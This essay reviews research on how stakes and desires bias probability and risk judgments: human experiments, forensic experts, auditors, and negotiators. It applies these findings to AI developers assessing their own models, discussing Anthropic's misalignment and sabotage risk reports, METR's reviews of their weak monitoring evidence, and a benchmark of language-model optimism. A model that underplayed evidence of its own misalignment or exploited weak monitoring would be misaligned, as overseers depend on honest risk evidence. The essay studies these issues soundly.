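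The guessing account also implied that luck should increase the bias, because predicting a chance event feels more like guessing. To test this, each pair raced both on a smooth track and on a board with bumps and posts that sent the cars off course. The students recognised that the second course involved far more luck, but it made no significant difference to their bias. In a separate online task, participants saw two grids of coloured squares for four seconds and predicted which robot's grid had more squares of a given colour. They favoured their own robot even when chance played no part. Adding a random element increased the bias a little in this task, but not reliably across all the studies. Balanced evidence did increase it overall, so the bias seems to depend more on how evenly balanced the evidence is than on whether luck is involved.

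### Asking what will happen or what is more likely

People usually make predictions by choosing between two options but judge likelihood on a scale, so the scale might be what protects them from bias. Park and colleagues tested this by giving both kinds of question two options. They flipped a coin to assign 269 students to the red or white team in a recorded basketball game, and promised them a candy bar if their team won. The video stopped with ten seconds left, when white had the ball but was one point behind. Some students were asked which team would win, and others which team was more likely to win.

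75.4 percent of the students predicted that their own team would win, but only 48.9 percent said that it was more likely to, even though the two questions should logically get the same answer. The researchers think people take a request for a prediction as an invitation to include a hunch. When 101 people rated descriptions of a coworker asking these questions about a football match, they saw the request for a prediction as somewhat more of a request for a hunch (3.34 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.88 for the question about likelihood).

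They found a similar pattern in a study of an obstacle race in which one athlete, Hobie, was narrowly ahead of the other, Cody. Of the participants assigned to Cody, 82.3 percent predicted that he would win, but only 44.2 percent called him the more likely winner. When a six-point scale replaced the two options, the share who rated him more likely to win fell only to 40.0 percent, which was not a significant difference.

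This study also shows that wanting an outcome can affect how likely people judge it to be. Among participants assigned to Hobie, only 15.3 percent thought Cody was more likely to win, compared with 44.2 percent of those assigned to Cody. Both groups had seen the same race, and nobody had told them the odds, so they had to weigh the evidence themselves. The zero effect in the card games is therefore a poor guide to how people estimate a probability from evidence they have to interpret.

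### Football fans and electric shocks

Wanting a candy bar is also a weak preference. *Hope Over Experience* (Massey, Simmons and Armor, 2011) studied fans of American professional football, whose preferences were stronger. Each week of the 2008 season, fans predicted the winner and margin of every game. The analysis covered the 386 people who answered in at least 14 of the 17 weeks. Participants could earn up to $3.50 a week for accuracy, less 25 cents for every point by which their predicted margins were wrong on average. The best forecasters could also win prizes, and everyone could see the standings.

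Fans predicted that their favourite teams would win 69 percent of their games, but the teams won half. With controls for the teams' strength and how well participants knew them, being a fan of a team still made participants about 16 percentage points more likely to predict that it would win. The bias was larger when fans said they wanted that week's win more. It was largest in close games, and fans picked their own team about 70 percent of the time when the bookmakers' point spread implied a 50 percent chance.

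After four months of results, fans' predictions about their favourite teams tracked the actual winners more closely, but they were still as optimistic as they had been after four weeks. Fans saw their errors every week, so this is evidence against the natural expectation that the prospect of being checked strongly restrains wishful forecasts.

Massey and colleagues write that people see unlikely wins as even chances when they desire them, but their data don't establish this, because they never asked the fans for a probability. A fan who picks the home-town team in 70 percent of evenly matched games may still think each team is equally likely to win. The fans may also have been picking out of loyalty, a possibility the researchers discuss at length. They reply that the bias faded when a win was very likely or very unlikely, and that simple loyalty would not have. This counts against blind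 loyalty, but it doesn't rule out fans who back their team whenever doing so isn't absurd. The margins that fans predicted were also biased, so the effect isn't confined to choosing between two options. Still, researchers can't randomly assign people a lifelong attachment to a team, so something other than desire could explain the bias.

*Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, *American Economic Review*, 2024) reports five experiments that controlled what participants feared. The 1,714 participants had to identify visual patterns, some of which could lead to an electric shock or a loss of money. They were less likely to identify a pattern correctly if it was threatening. The effect was stronger when the patterns were ambiguous.

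Of these studies, this one is closest to a safety judge's work, because participants had to classify something in front of them and not just guess what would happen next. It also offers some evidence that participants believed their answers. Higher pay for accuracy reduced errors only when more mental effort could make the pattern clearer. If participants had recognised the bad pattern but declined to say so, higher pay should have made them more honest whether or not effort helped. However, Engelmann and colleagues found no wishful thinking when the patterns could bring monetary gains, and they conclude that negative emotions are an important cause. Wanting a prize may therefore affect judgment differently from dreading a shock, so a result about one may not apply to the other.

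### When bad outcomes seem more likely

Having something at stake can also make people more pessimistic. Krizan and Windschitl ran a trivia contest in which participants earned more money if their teammate beat an opponent, and asked them to estimate the teammate's probability of winning in each of 20 categories. Participants were too optimistic about easy categories, such as fast-food chains, and too pessimistic about hard ones, such as baroque music. Overall, they showed no bias in favour of the teammate. Wanting the teammate to win may have made participants think mostly about the teammate, so that they noticed the teammate probably knew little about baroque music but overlooked that the opponent probably knew little about it too.

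For risk, the more important result is the severity effect, in which people judge a bad event to be more probable because it would be worse. Harris, Corner and Hahn reported it in *Estimating the Probability of Negative Events* (2009). They gave participants an objective, unambiguous display of the chance that a controllable event would happen, and varied how bad the event would be. Participants gave a higher probability when the event was extremely bad than when it was closer to neutral, although the display supported the same estimate in both cases.

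That last detail is central to their explanation. As in Weber's account, people shade their estimates to avoid the worse error, which is guessing too low when someone could still prevent the harm. If nobody can prevent it, guessing too low is no worse than guessing too high, so people have no reason to exaggerate. Harris and colleagues concluded that an outcome's badness does not by itself bias probability estimates. On this view, severity affects the probability people report more than what they believe, and the effect should depend on whether the estimate will guide a decision.

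This could also explain why fear seems to have opposite effects in the two sets of experiments. In the shock experiments it was the pattern that brought the shock, whatever the participant said about it, so a reassuring mistake had some emotional benefit and a limited price. Where there is still time to prevent a harm, reassurance is much more expensive. I have to be careful not to overstate the fit, though:

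 the tasks differ in many other ways, and a proper test would vary control while keeping the task the same.

Other researchers have explained pessimism differently. Bilgin, in *Losses Loom More Likely Than Gains* (2012), attributes it to people's tendency to imagine losses. Vosgerau, in *How Prevalent Is Wishful Thinking?* (2010), proposed the stake-likelihood hypothesis, which holds that having any stake in an event makes it seem more likely, whether the person hopes for it or dreads it. On this account, the stake causes arousal, which people mistake for a sense that the event is going to happen. The hypothesis would have explained both optimism and pessimism with a single mechanism.

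The hypothesis has not held up well. De Molière and Harris (2016) attempted direct replications of Vosgerau's experiments and also tested the same idea in new ways, and neither approach supported it. The unequal consequences of error remain a better explanation of the severity effect, although Park and colleagues point out that researchers in this area often stipulate that too much optimism does more harm than too much pessimism. A real decision requires evidence for that assumption.

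### Implications for safety verdicts

If safety judges behave like the people in these experiments, their verdicts should be most open to bias on borderline items. The bleach answer is like a race between two evenly matched cars, because a judge can defend either verdict. A preference is much less likely to change the verdict on a recipe for nerve gas. A test made up mostly of clear cases could therefore miss a substantial bias. If one item in ten is borderline, and a stake shifts the rate of "unsafe" verdicts on those items by 30 percentage points, the overall rate changes by only 3 points.

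Asking for a probability should help, but the basketball and obstacle-race studies suggest that the wording of the question matters at least as much as the number of options. "Is this answer more likely to be harmful than harmless?" directs a judge to the evidence more clearly than "Is this answer harmful?" The clearer wording would not remove the bias entirely, because a safety judge, like the people watching the race, has to estimate the odds from evidence open to interpretation.

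A stake might make a rater harsher rather than more lenient. A rater who hopes that a product will pass has a reason to see less harm in the bleach answer. But if the same rater is asked to imagine a child following the answer and can stop its release, they have a reason to report more harm. An experiment that tests only for leniency would miss this second effect. If both effects occur at once, they could cancel out and leave an average that looks unbiased.

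## Do people with something to gain judge risk differently?

Professionals' judgments shift towards the side that hires them, even when researchers assign the sides at random. In some experiments people's private estimates shift too, although they are paid for accuracy, so they probably believe what they say. In other settings people seem to know the truth and report something else. Nobody appears to have run a comparable experiment on people who estimate the risk from AI. Developers' interests plausibly affect how they judge their own models, but there is little evidence of how much.

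### Forensic experts

In some US states, a court can keep a sex offender confined after a prison sentence ends if it finds that the offender is likely to commit another such crime. Each side hires psychologists or psychiatrists to assess the risk, and when opposing experts score the same offender, their scores tend to favor the side that hired them. Lawyers may pick experts who already lean their way, so this doesn't show that being hired by one side changes an expert's opinion.

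In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) ran a study in which lawyers did not choose the experts. They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same files on four offenders, and led some to believe that they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores. The largest gap for any offender was 0.85 standard deviations, which means that a typical prosecution expert gave a higher score than about 80 percent of the defence experts.

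The experts used two standard instruments. The Static-99R relies mostly on facts such as age and past convictions, while the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised requires judgments about traits such as lack of remorse. *Predicting Sexual Crime*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that the bias was much larger on the Psychopathy Checklist, the more subjective instrument.

Taking a side changed the experts' scores, but the experiment can't establish whether it changed their beliefs, their decision thresholds or only what they wrote down. Any of these can happen more easily with a subjective instrument. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed* points out that deliberate slanting would breach the profession's guidelines. Many experts presumably avoid it for that reason, but Murrie and colleagues did not ask for a second, private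 score that could have revealed a difference between what the experts thought and what they reported.

### Auditors and company valuations

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, did ask for private judgments. Their first experiment, however, was closer to the forensic one. They gave 139 auditors from one of the Big Four accounting firms five hypothetical cases in which the accounting rules had no clear answer. Half of the auditors imagined that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. (Nine later withdrew their answers.)

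The company's auditors approved its accounting 29 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for the investor's auditors. The company's auditors may only have had a lower standard for approval. The auditors also said what the right accounting would be, which is closer to a measure of what they believed. Those answers also favored the company, but the difference was not statistically significant. Having auditors work out their own answer before assessing the company's did not detectably change the bias.

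In the second experiment, 112 people, mostly young adults and not professional auditors, worked in groups of four. One played the buyer of a fictional company, one the seller, and the other two were their agents. All four read the same information. After openly advising their clients, each agent wrote a valuation that only the experimenter would see, with instructions to be as impartial as possible. Eight professors of accounting and finance had valued the company at $14 million, and agents earned an extra $3 if their private valuation was within $3 million of that.

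The sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. An agent who had knowingly exaggerated in public could have corrected the figure in private, and was offered a small reward for doing so. Moore and colleagues conclude that the agents believed their biased figures. The agents realised that their role had influenced them but badly underestimated the effect. Buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their valuations by about $130,000, but their average was $4.2 million below the experts' figure.

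I find this fairly convincing

 evidence of a changed belief, though three dollars is not much of a reason to rethink a valuation. It is weaker evidence of wishful thinking. The agents had just read their client's own valuation, which may have served as a starting point for theirs. The gap between the two sides remained significant after Moore and colleagues controlled for this, but other explanations remain. Someone who has spent an hour advising a seller will have the seller's arguments fresh in mind, and may overvalue the company without wanting it to be valuable.

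The results on pay make desire for money an especially poor explanation of the bias. Some agents received a flat $9, some earned more if the price suited their client, and some could hope for future business from the client. Private bias did not differ significantly between these groups. The flat-fee agents had nothing to gain from a high or low price but still favoured their client in their valuations. In a third experiment, everyone received a flat fee, and sellers' agents still gave higher private valuations than buyers' agents ($16.5 million compared with $11.3 million). A few minutes of friendly conversation with the client beforehand did not detectably increase the bias. These experiments each had only 56 agents across six conditions, so they could easily have missed a moderate effect of money or friendship.

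### Negotiators who read the same case

Experiments on lawsuits give a better idea of when the bias enters. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews studies in which participants played the plaintiff or the defendant in a dispute over a traffic accident. Everyone read the same case materials, predicted how much a judge would award, and then tried to settle. Participants earned a bonus if their prediction was close to the judge's actual award, and the other side did not see the prediction, so they gained nothing by bluffing.

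When participants knew their role before they read the materials, plaintiffs expected the judge to award about $18,600 more than defendants did, and 28 percent of pairs failed to settle. When they learned their role only after reading, the gap in predictions was about $6,900 and only 6 percent failed to settle. Both groups had the same roles and the same money at stake when they made their predictions, so the timing should have made little difference if participants were just reporting what suited them. People who already had a side seem to have read the evidence differently, and Babcock and Loewenstein attribute the bias to selective evaluation of information.

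A remedy aimed at how participants read the evidence also reduced the bias. When the researchers told participants about the bias and had them list the weaknesses of their own case, the share of pairs that failed to settle fell from 35 to 4 percent. Babcock and Loewenstein also describe a field study of salary negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania, in which each side tended to choose comparison districts whose salaries supported its position. A developer that chooses which benchmarks to compare its model on could similarly pick those that favor it.

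### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat requires many industrial plants to have a private auditor measure their pollution. Traditionally, the plant chose and paid the auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with the state's regulator that changed this for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. The new system assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements, and in the second year the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

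Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but independent measurements showed that 59 percent did. Auditors in the new system were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit. The plants then cut their emissions by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, presumably because a true report could get them into trouble with the regulator.

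These auditors had probably not convinced themselves that the air was clean. Many of the false readings fell just below the legal limit, where someone inventing a number would put it. Sincere mistakes would have been more scattered. Auditors who worked under both systems also reported more honestly under the new one, which would be odd if they had sincerely misjudged the plants. Some may never have taken the measurement, in which case they had no belief about the exact figure to distort.

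The reform's results were impressive, but it combined several changes. Duflo and colleagues cannot tell from the overall result how much of the improvement came from who chose the auditor, who paid, or the threat of a repeat measurement. If most of it came from the repeat measurements, the lesson will be harder to apply to AI, because a technician can remeasure a chimney's emissions but has no instrument for measuring the probability that a model will cause a catastrophe.

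### When a developer assesses its own model

An AI developer benefits from a favourable safety assessment and also holds most of the evidence. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic assessed the risk that its models would act against human intentions in high-stakes settings and cause a catastrophe. It argued that the models were unlikely to be very capable of causing harm unnoticed, that severe hidden misalignment was unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit some kinds of damage. It rated the overall risk "low", up from "very low" in its previous report, although it said the evidence could still plausibly support the older rating. The report also includes a review of the risk assessment written by Claude, which is itself an Anthropic model.

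METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, examined the argument. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples withheld from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring of the models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

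METR's agreement is therefore poor support for Anthropic's reasoning. Two engineers may agree that a bridge is safe, one because the steel is sound and the other because only cyclists use it. They will disagree as soon as lorries start to cross. If a model is safe mainly because its abilities are limited, that reason weakens as models become more capable, whereas an argument based on good alignment training might seem as strong as ever. A developer that took METR's agreement as a general endorsement could then rely on a weak alignment argument for a model whose safety depends on it.

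The agreement also wasn't independent. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as "relatively lightweight" and based it only on Anthropic's internal report, so a mistake in the underlying evidence could have misled both organisations. They also weren't confident that the methods would have detected a higher risk. A reassuring result is informative only to the extent that a dangerous model would have produced a different one. In an invented example, there is a 10 percent chance that the risk is high, and an assessment rates the risk as low 95 percent of the time when it is low and 80 percent of the time when it is high. A low rating then reduces the chance that the risk is high only to about 9 percent.

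METR's criticism is not enough to show that the people at Anthropic were engaging in wishful thinking, because we would also expect weak arguments for welcome conclusions from careful authors in a field without good methods. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught models to do well on alignment tests. Time pressure and commercial secrecy could also leave gaps in an argument, whatever its authors hoped to find.

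METR has found such gaps repeatedly. In March, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but considered several supporting claims weak. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's case about the risks of automating AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from that July's models was low, but added that the models might plausibly have already crossed the threshold meant to give early warning.

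If all the gaps made the models look safer than the evidence justified, this would be more suspicious than a mixture of errors, but a shared mistaken theory could explain it as well as desire could. A better test would be whether the same authors accept an equally weak argument for a conclusion they dislike. If they let a poor experiment reassure them but demand three replications of an alarming one, their standards depend on the conclusion. Anthropic's decision to raise its rating when it could have defended the lower one is only slight evidence against a simple explanation based on wishful thinking, because "low" is still a reassuring verdict and a company may gain credibility by seeming frank.

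Anthropic's authors and METR's reviewers could put the same probability on a catastrophe and still disagree about how much evidence a developer needs before it continues, so part of their dispute may not be about belief. Words such as "low" and "adequate" hide this difference. It would help if each side separately gave numerical estimates.

### Comparing estimates by employer

There is little survey evidence on whether AI researchers who work for AI companies estimate risk differently from those who don't. In 2021 Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sent two questions about existential risk from AI to about 117 people working on the subject at OpenAI and at several research groups outside the companies. Only 44 replied, too few to compare employers with any confidence. All of them already worked on AI risk, so they do not represent the ordinary staff of an AI company.

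A much larger survey would still face a selection problem. People who think the risk is low are probably more willing to join an AI company, so its staff could give lower estimates even if the job changed nobody's mind. Suppose that out of 1,000 researchers, half put the risk of catastrophe at 5 percent and half at 30 percent. If 40 percent of the first group and 10 percent of the second join AI companies, and nobody changes their estimate, the companies will have 200 researchers from the first group and 50 from the second. Their average estimate will be 10 percent, while the average among the remaining researchers will be 20 percent. Some readers would see that gap and wrongly conclude that salaries had influenced the employees' estimates.

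Selection can also hide a real bias. Some people join AI companies because they think the risk is high and want to reduce it from the inside. If the job then lowered their estimates, those estimates might end up close to the average outsider's, and a survey would find no gap. And when employees who grow more worried resign, the average risk estimate among those who remain falls, even though no one has become more optimistic.

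Employees also see unreleased models, internal incidents and failed safety measures, which could make them better informed than outsiders and either more or less worried. Murrie and colleagues avoided this difference in information by giving everyone the same files, but a survey cannot do so.

No published study seems to isolate the effect of stake on estimates of AI risk. Researchers could question people before they apply for jobs at AI companies and again a year later, and compare those who narrowly got an offer with those who narrowly missed one. This would deal with much of the selection problem, though the new employees would still learn things that the others didn't. Researchers could also adapt the forensic experiment by giving independent experts the same technical report on a model, telling half that the developer had hired them and half that a group campaigning against it had,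 and asking for a private estimate of the risk. Since nobody knows the true risk, they would have to reward experts for coming close to a neutral panel's estimate, as Moore and colleagues did. This experiment would show whether being hired by one side changes an expert's estimate, but not how years of employment and a large shareholding affect it.

### Evaluators and critics have stakes too

Under the rules in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), an outside evaluator shouldn't hold equity in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially or operationally. These rules are sensible, but Moore and colleagues' flat-fee agents were biased even though they had no financial interest in the price. If that result carries over to safety evaluation, an evaluator without shares in Anthropic could still come to adopt Anthropic's point of view by working closely with its staff.

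Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, thinks METR is already too close to AI companies. Gyges quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that accountants with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit. The finding that a brief chat didn't detectably increase agents' bias does little to defend METR, because a few minutes of conversation is hardly comparable to years of friendship.

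Access may matter more to an evaluator than money. In September, METR (2026) published a short assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 under an unpaid agreement. The assessment relied mainly on information from Anthropic, which could review and edit the text before METR approved the final version. Anthropic also had the right to veto Jurkovic and colleagues' October review of its misalignment argument. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions during that process. But an evaluator that depends on a company's cooperation has a reason to stay on good terms with it, and might soften its first draft without being asked.

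METR's willingness to criticise Anthropic in public is evidence against the crudest version of this worry, but it is not conclusive, because an evaluator that never criticised anyone would soon lose its reputation. Agreeing with the main conclusion while criticising the argument may be an honest response to the evidence, but it also suits an organisation that needs both credibility and access.

Critics of AI companies also have interests. A researcher who has predicted disaster for ten years would be embarrassed to be wrong, and a charity that raises money to prevent a catastrophe may struggle if donors come to think it unlikely. Newsletter writers gain readers from bold accusations. Critics may also be sincerely drawn to higher estimates, since people sometimes report a higher probability of a severe harm when there is still time to prevent it. We can't conclude from these interests that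 critics overestimate the risk, just as we can't conclude from an engineer's shares that the engineer underestimates it. In both cases we would need to know how the estimate would change without the interest.

Cotra argues for involving outside scientists even though they also have a stake in the outcome. Like company employees, they would suffer if humans lost control of AI, but they have much less to gain from faster development, so they would probably strike a different balance between safety and speed. Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, partly so that other scientists can form their own view and partly so that companies cannot get away with hiring overly friendly evaluators.

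For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR extensive access to confidential information. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other AI developers move faster. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and role and preference influence judgment most when evidence is ambiguous. Outside readers cannot check which interpretation the redacted evidence favours.

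## Do language models give good outcomes higher probabilities?

*OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that they do, but the score it uses to rate 14 of 16 models as optimistic is misleading. The score measures whether a model's answers to two opposite questions add up to 100, and a model can fail that test without favouring good outcomes. Other studies have found that models favour good outcomes in some tasks and bad ones in others, but these studies usually change more than how desirable the outcome is, so the cause is hard to identify.

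### Two questions about one event

Cho and Koshiyama wrote 60 short scenarios about everyday life, study, business, work projects, health habits and public policy, and left out any figures for how often such things succeed. In one, a student facing a final exam has attended most classes but finds some topics less familiar than others. They asked each model for the probability that the student passes and, separately, for the probability that the student does not. The two questions are a complementary pair. Exactly one of the two things will happen, so the answers should add up to 100 percent. The score for each pair is

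score = P(good) + P(bad) − 100

and a model's overall score is its average across the pairs. Cho and Koshiyama call a positive score optimistic and a negative one pessimistic.

Fourteen models had positive scores, from +4.2 for Google's Gemini Pro 3.1 to +16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash, from the Chinese company Zhipu. Only two models, both from Anthropic, had negative scores: Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7). These figures leave out answers of exactly 50, which the researchers treat as refusals to commit, but including them changes no score by more than 1.3 points. When the researchers put the scenarios to 17 models in six languages, scores varied 4.7 times as much between models as between languages. The benchmark therefore measures a real and fairly stable feature of each model, though this comparison doesn't show what that feature is.

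As a control, Cho and Koshiyama wrote 15 items that stated the odds, such as a graduate programme that accepts 25 percent of applicants. The average score on these items was zero. They infer that the bias appears only when a model has to work out a probability itself rather than read it from the text. That may be true, but a model that has just read "25 percent" only has to subtract from 100 to get the chance of rejection. The card experiments that stated the exact odds had the same weakness.

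### What the score measures

Suppose the student has a 50 percent chance of passing. A model that gives a 70 percent chance of passing and a 30 percent chance of failing is 20 points too optimistic, but it scores 0 because the two probabilities add up to 100. A model that gives 30 and 70 is 20 points too pessimistic and also scores 0. A model that gives 57 percent for each scores +14, even though it gives both outcomes the same probability.

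The formula can give hopeful answers a pessimistic score. The paper's abstract describes a model that puts a startup's chance of success at 70 percent and its chance of failure at 15, and presents the missing 15 points as the kind of distortion the benchmark exposes. Most people would call those answers hopeful, but they score 70 + 15 − 100 = −15, about twice as far below zero as Sonnet's average. In a real example from the appendix, GPT-5.4 gives the student a 72 percent chance of passing and a 20 percent chance of failing. Cho and Koshiyama call this pair, which scores −8, a pessimistic response.

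To see which outcome a model favours, we need the difference between its answers, and the score uses only their sum. An answer of 20 for failing implies 80 for passing. Averaging that with the direct answer of 72 gives a combined estimate of 76. In general,

combined P(good) = [P(good) + 100 − P(bad)]/2 = 50 + [P(good) − P(bad)]/2.

If a model adds five percentage points to the probability of every event it is asked about, the two additions cancel out in the combined estimate but raise the score by ten points.

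Cho and Koshiyama report six models' separate averages on the good and bad questions, using data from a smaller pilot run. The combined estimates in the last column come from those averages.

| Model | Good outcome | Bad outcome | Score | Combined P(good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3 | 55.8 | +13.1 | 50.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2 | 55.5 | +9.7 | 49.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8 | 56.4 | +6.1 | 46.7 |
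| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8 | 51.2 | +5.0 | 51.3 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1 | 55.6 | +3.8 | 46.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4 | 48.9 | −7.7 | 47.3 |

The scores span almost 21 points, but the combined estimates span only about five. GPT-5.4-mini has the highest score of the six models, yet its combined estimate is less than one point above 50. Sonnet's is about 2.8 points below 50. Haiku and Gemini Pro, which both count as optimistic on the benchmark, give good outcomes slightly lower probabilities than Sonnet does.

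Cho and Koshiyama's practical advice contains the same confusion. On scenarios about health habits, GPT-5.4-mini scores +19.9 and Sonnet −10.2, and they write that the two models' answers about whether someone will keep exercising would differ by 30 percentage points. Those scores are sums of two answers, so the answers themselves could differ by less. If one model gave 60 for both questions and the other gave 45 for both, their scores would differ by 30 points but their answers by only 15.

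Even the combined estimates don't show whether a model is optimistic, because the students and shopkeepers are invented and nobody knows the true rates. A combined estimate of 47 percent is too hopeful if 40 percent of such ventures succeed, and too gloomy if 60 percent do. Cho and Koshiyama say that Sonnet is nearly accurate about bad outcomes and underestimates good ones, but they are comparing its answers with 50 percent, which is not a known true rate for any of the scenarios. In one scenario, a person has kept up a home exercise routine for two weeks, and many readers will suspect that the chance of it lasting is well below half. Cho and Koshiyama acknowledge elsewhere that the score measures internal consistency and not error.

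The paper also responds to the arithmetic. It separates the two averages and attributes GPT-5.4-mini's score to inflating both answers ("compound overclaim"), not to favouring good outcomes. It reserves "classical optimism" for a model that is above 50 on good outcomes and below 50 on bad ones. This distinction is sensible, but it undermines the headline result because none of the six models meets the definition. Both GPT models and Gemini Flash are above 50 on both questions, and Sonnet is below 50 on both. Haiku and Gemini Pro are below 50 on good outcomes and above 50 on bad ones, which is the paper's definition of pessimism, though Haiku is only 0.2 points below 50 on good outcomes.

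### Why would the answers add up to more than 100?

One possible reason is acquiescence, the survey researchers' term for a habit of agreeing with whatever the question suggests. Cho and Koshiyama cite Braun (2025), *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, as having found this habit in language models, but Braun's English results showed a tendency to answer "no". Braun gave five models questions about legal texts, first as a choice between two labels ("valid" or "void") and then in yes-or-no form ("Is this clause valid?"). In English, the yes-or-no form made the answer equivalent to "no" between 31 and 203 percent more common. Four of the five models also leaned towards "no" when Braun asked whether they *disagreed*, so that "no" meant agreement. In German and Polish there was no clear pattern.

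*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that some models lean strongly towards "yes" and others strongly towards "no". A general habit of agreeing is therefore unlikely to explain the positive scores, although a model that tends to say "no" could still give high numbers when asked for a probability.

A more promising explanation is that a question about an event directs attention to the reasons it might happen. When the question is about passing, the student's good attendance seems important, and when it is about failing, the unfamiliar topics do. This would raise both answers even if the model didn't prefer either outcome. People made a similar mistake in the trivia contest described earlier, where they thought mostly about their teammate and neglected the opponent. This explanation doesn't account for Sonnet's answers, which add up to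 less than 100.

*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* applies the same formula to pairs of words. The percentages that models assign to "likely" and "unlikely" add up to about 4 points less than 100, and those that people assign add up to 15 points less. This shortfall doesn't show that people are pessimistic. The researchers describe it as an inconsistency between the two percentages, and they note that it doesn't show which word's percentage is off.

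Incoherent probabilities can still cause harm, because a safety judge's verdict can depend on the wording of the question even if the judge has no preference about the outcome. Suppose a judge gives a 57 percent probability when asked whether the bleach answer is harmful, and a 56 percent probability when asked whether it is harmless. If the threshold for blocking is a 50 percent chance of harm, an operator who asks the first question will block the answer, while one who asks the second will infer a 44 percent chance of harm and allow it.

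### Training, warnings and changes of task

Cho and Koshiyama also compared eleven "base" models, which have learned only to continue text, with versions trained further to act as assistants. The further training lowered the score in all five pairs from Alibaba's Qwen family, by 5.6 to 16.2 points, and raised it in all four pairs from Meta's Llama family, by 15.2 to 40.9 points. In the remaining two pairs, the score rose from −17.5 to +36.0 for Google's Gemma-2-2b and fell by 2.8 points for Mistral-Small-24B. Some of the comparisons are shaky, because the two larger Llama base models gave usable answers only about 60 percent of the time and the Mistral base model about 11 percent.

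Cho and Koshiyama conclude that this later training determines the direction of the bias. The Qwen and Llama results are good evidence that it changes how models answer complementary questions, but not that it makes them optimistic or pessimistic. After its training, the Gemma model's probabilities for a good outcome and its opposite added up to 136 percent on average, which is better described as incoherence than as optimism.

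The researchers then warned GPT-5.4 that AI systems often overestimate good outcomes and underestimate bad ones, and asked it to correct for this. Its average estimate fell from 49.5 to 46.0. They report that this removed only about a third of the model's score of +10.0, and conclude that the bias does not come only from the prompt. But the drop in the average estimate can't be compared directly with the score, because the score adds two answers together. If both answers fell by 3.5 points, the score would fall by 7, from 10 to 3.

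A model that followed the warning perfectly would lower its estimates of good outcomes and raise its estimates of bad ones. If it changed each by five points, its score would still be +10, so we can't conclude from the persistent score that any optimism remained.

In a pilot with seven models and ten scenarios, the sign of the score depended on the task. When models rated how strongly they would recommend a course of action and its alternative, six of the seven had negative scores, from −13 to about −70. When they rated the significance of opportunities and risks, all seven had positive scores, from +16 to +42. Cho and Koshiyama interpret the recommendations as cautious and the significance ratings as optimistic, and advise testing a model separately on each kind of task.

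The advice is good, but the formula suits these tasks even less than it suits probabilities. Llama 3.3's score of about −70 means that its two recommendations added up to about 30, for example 15 for acting and 15 for the alternative. An adviser who strongly preferred the cautious option might give 15 to acting and 85 to waiting, for a score of 0. Opportunities and risks can both be very significant, so there is no reason for their ratings to add up to 100.

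### Keeping the event fixed

A better test would keep the event the same and change only whether it is good or bad, as the marked-card experiments did with people. For instance, a model could be given details of the soil, the weather and the age of a packet of seeds, then asked to estimate the probability that more than half will germinate. In one version, a children's charity receives a donation if they do, and in the other it loses one. The consequence must not affect the event. A village council's vote would be a poor choice, because councillors are less likely to vote "yes" if they know it will close the clinic, so a sensible forecaster would lower the estimate.

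Asking both complementary questions in each version would help. Suppose that when germination helps the charity, the model gives 62 percent for more than half the seeds germinating and 50 percent for half or fewer. When germination hurts the charity, it gives 58 and 54. Both versions have a score of +12, but averaging the first answer with 100 minus the second gives a combined estimate of 56 percent in the first version and 52 in the second. The four-point difference is the effect of desirability. Measuring it doesn't require knowing how many seeds germinate, because the true rate is the same in both versions.

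Such a test could also vary who benefits. In OptimismBench, Cho and Koshiyama told models that they were outside observers and should estimate each outcome regardless of whether it was good or bad. The models therefore had no stated stake in the outcomes, unlike a judge whose verdict might shut down a related model.

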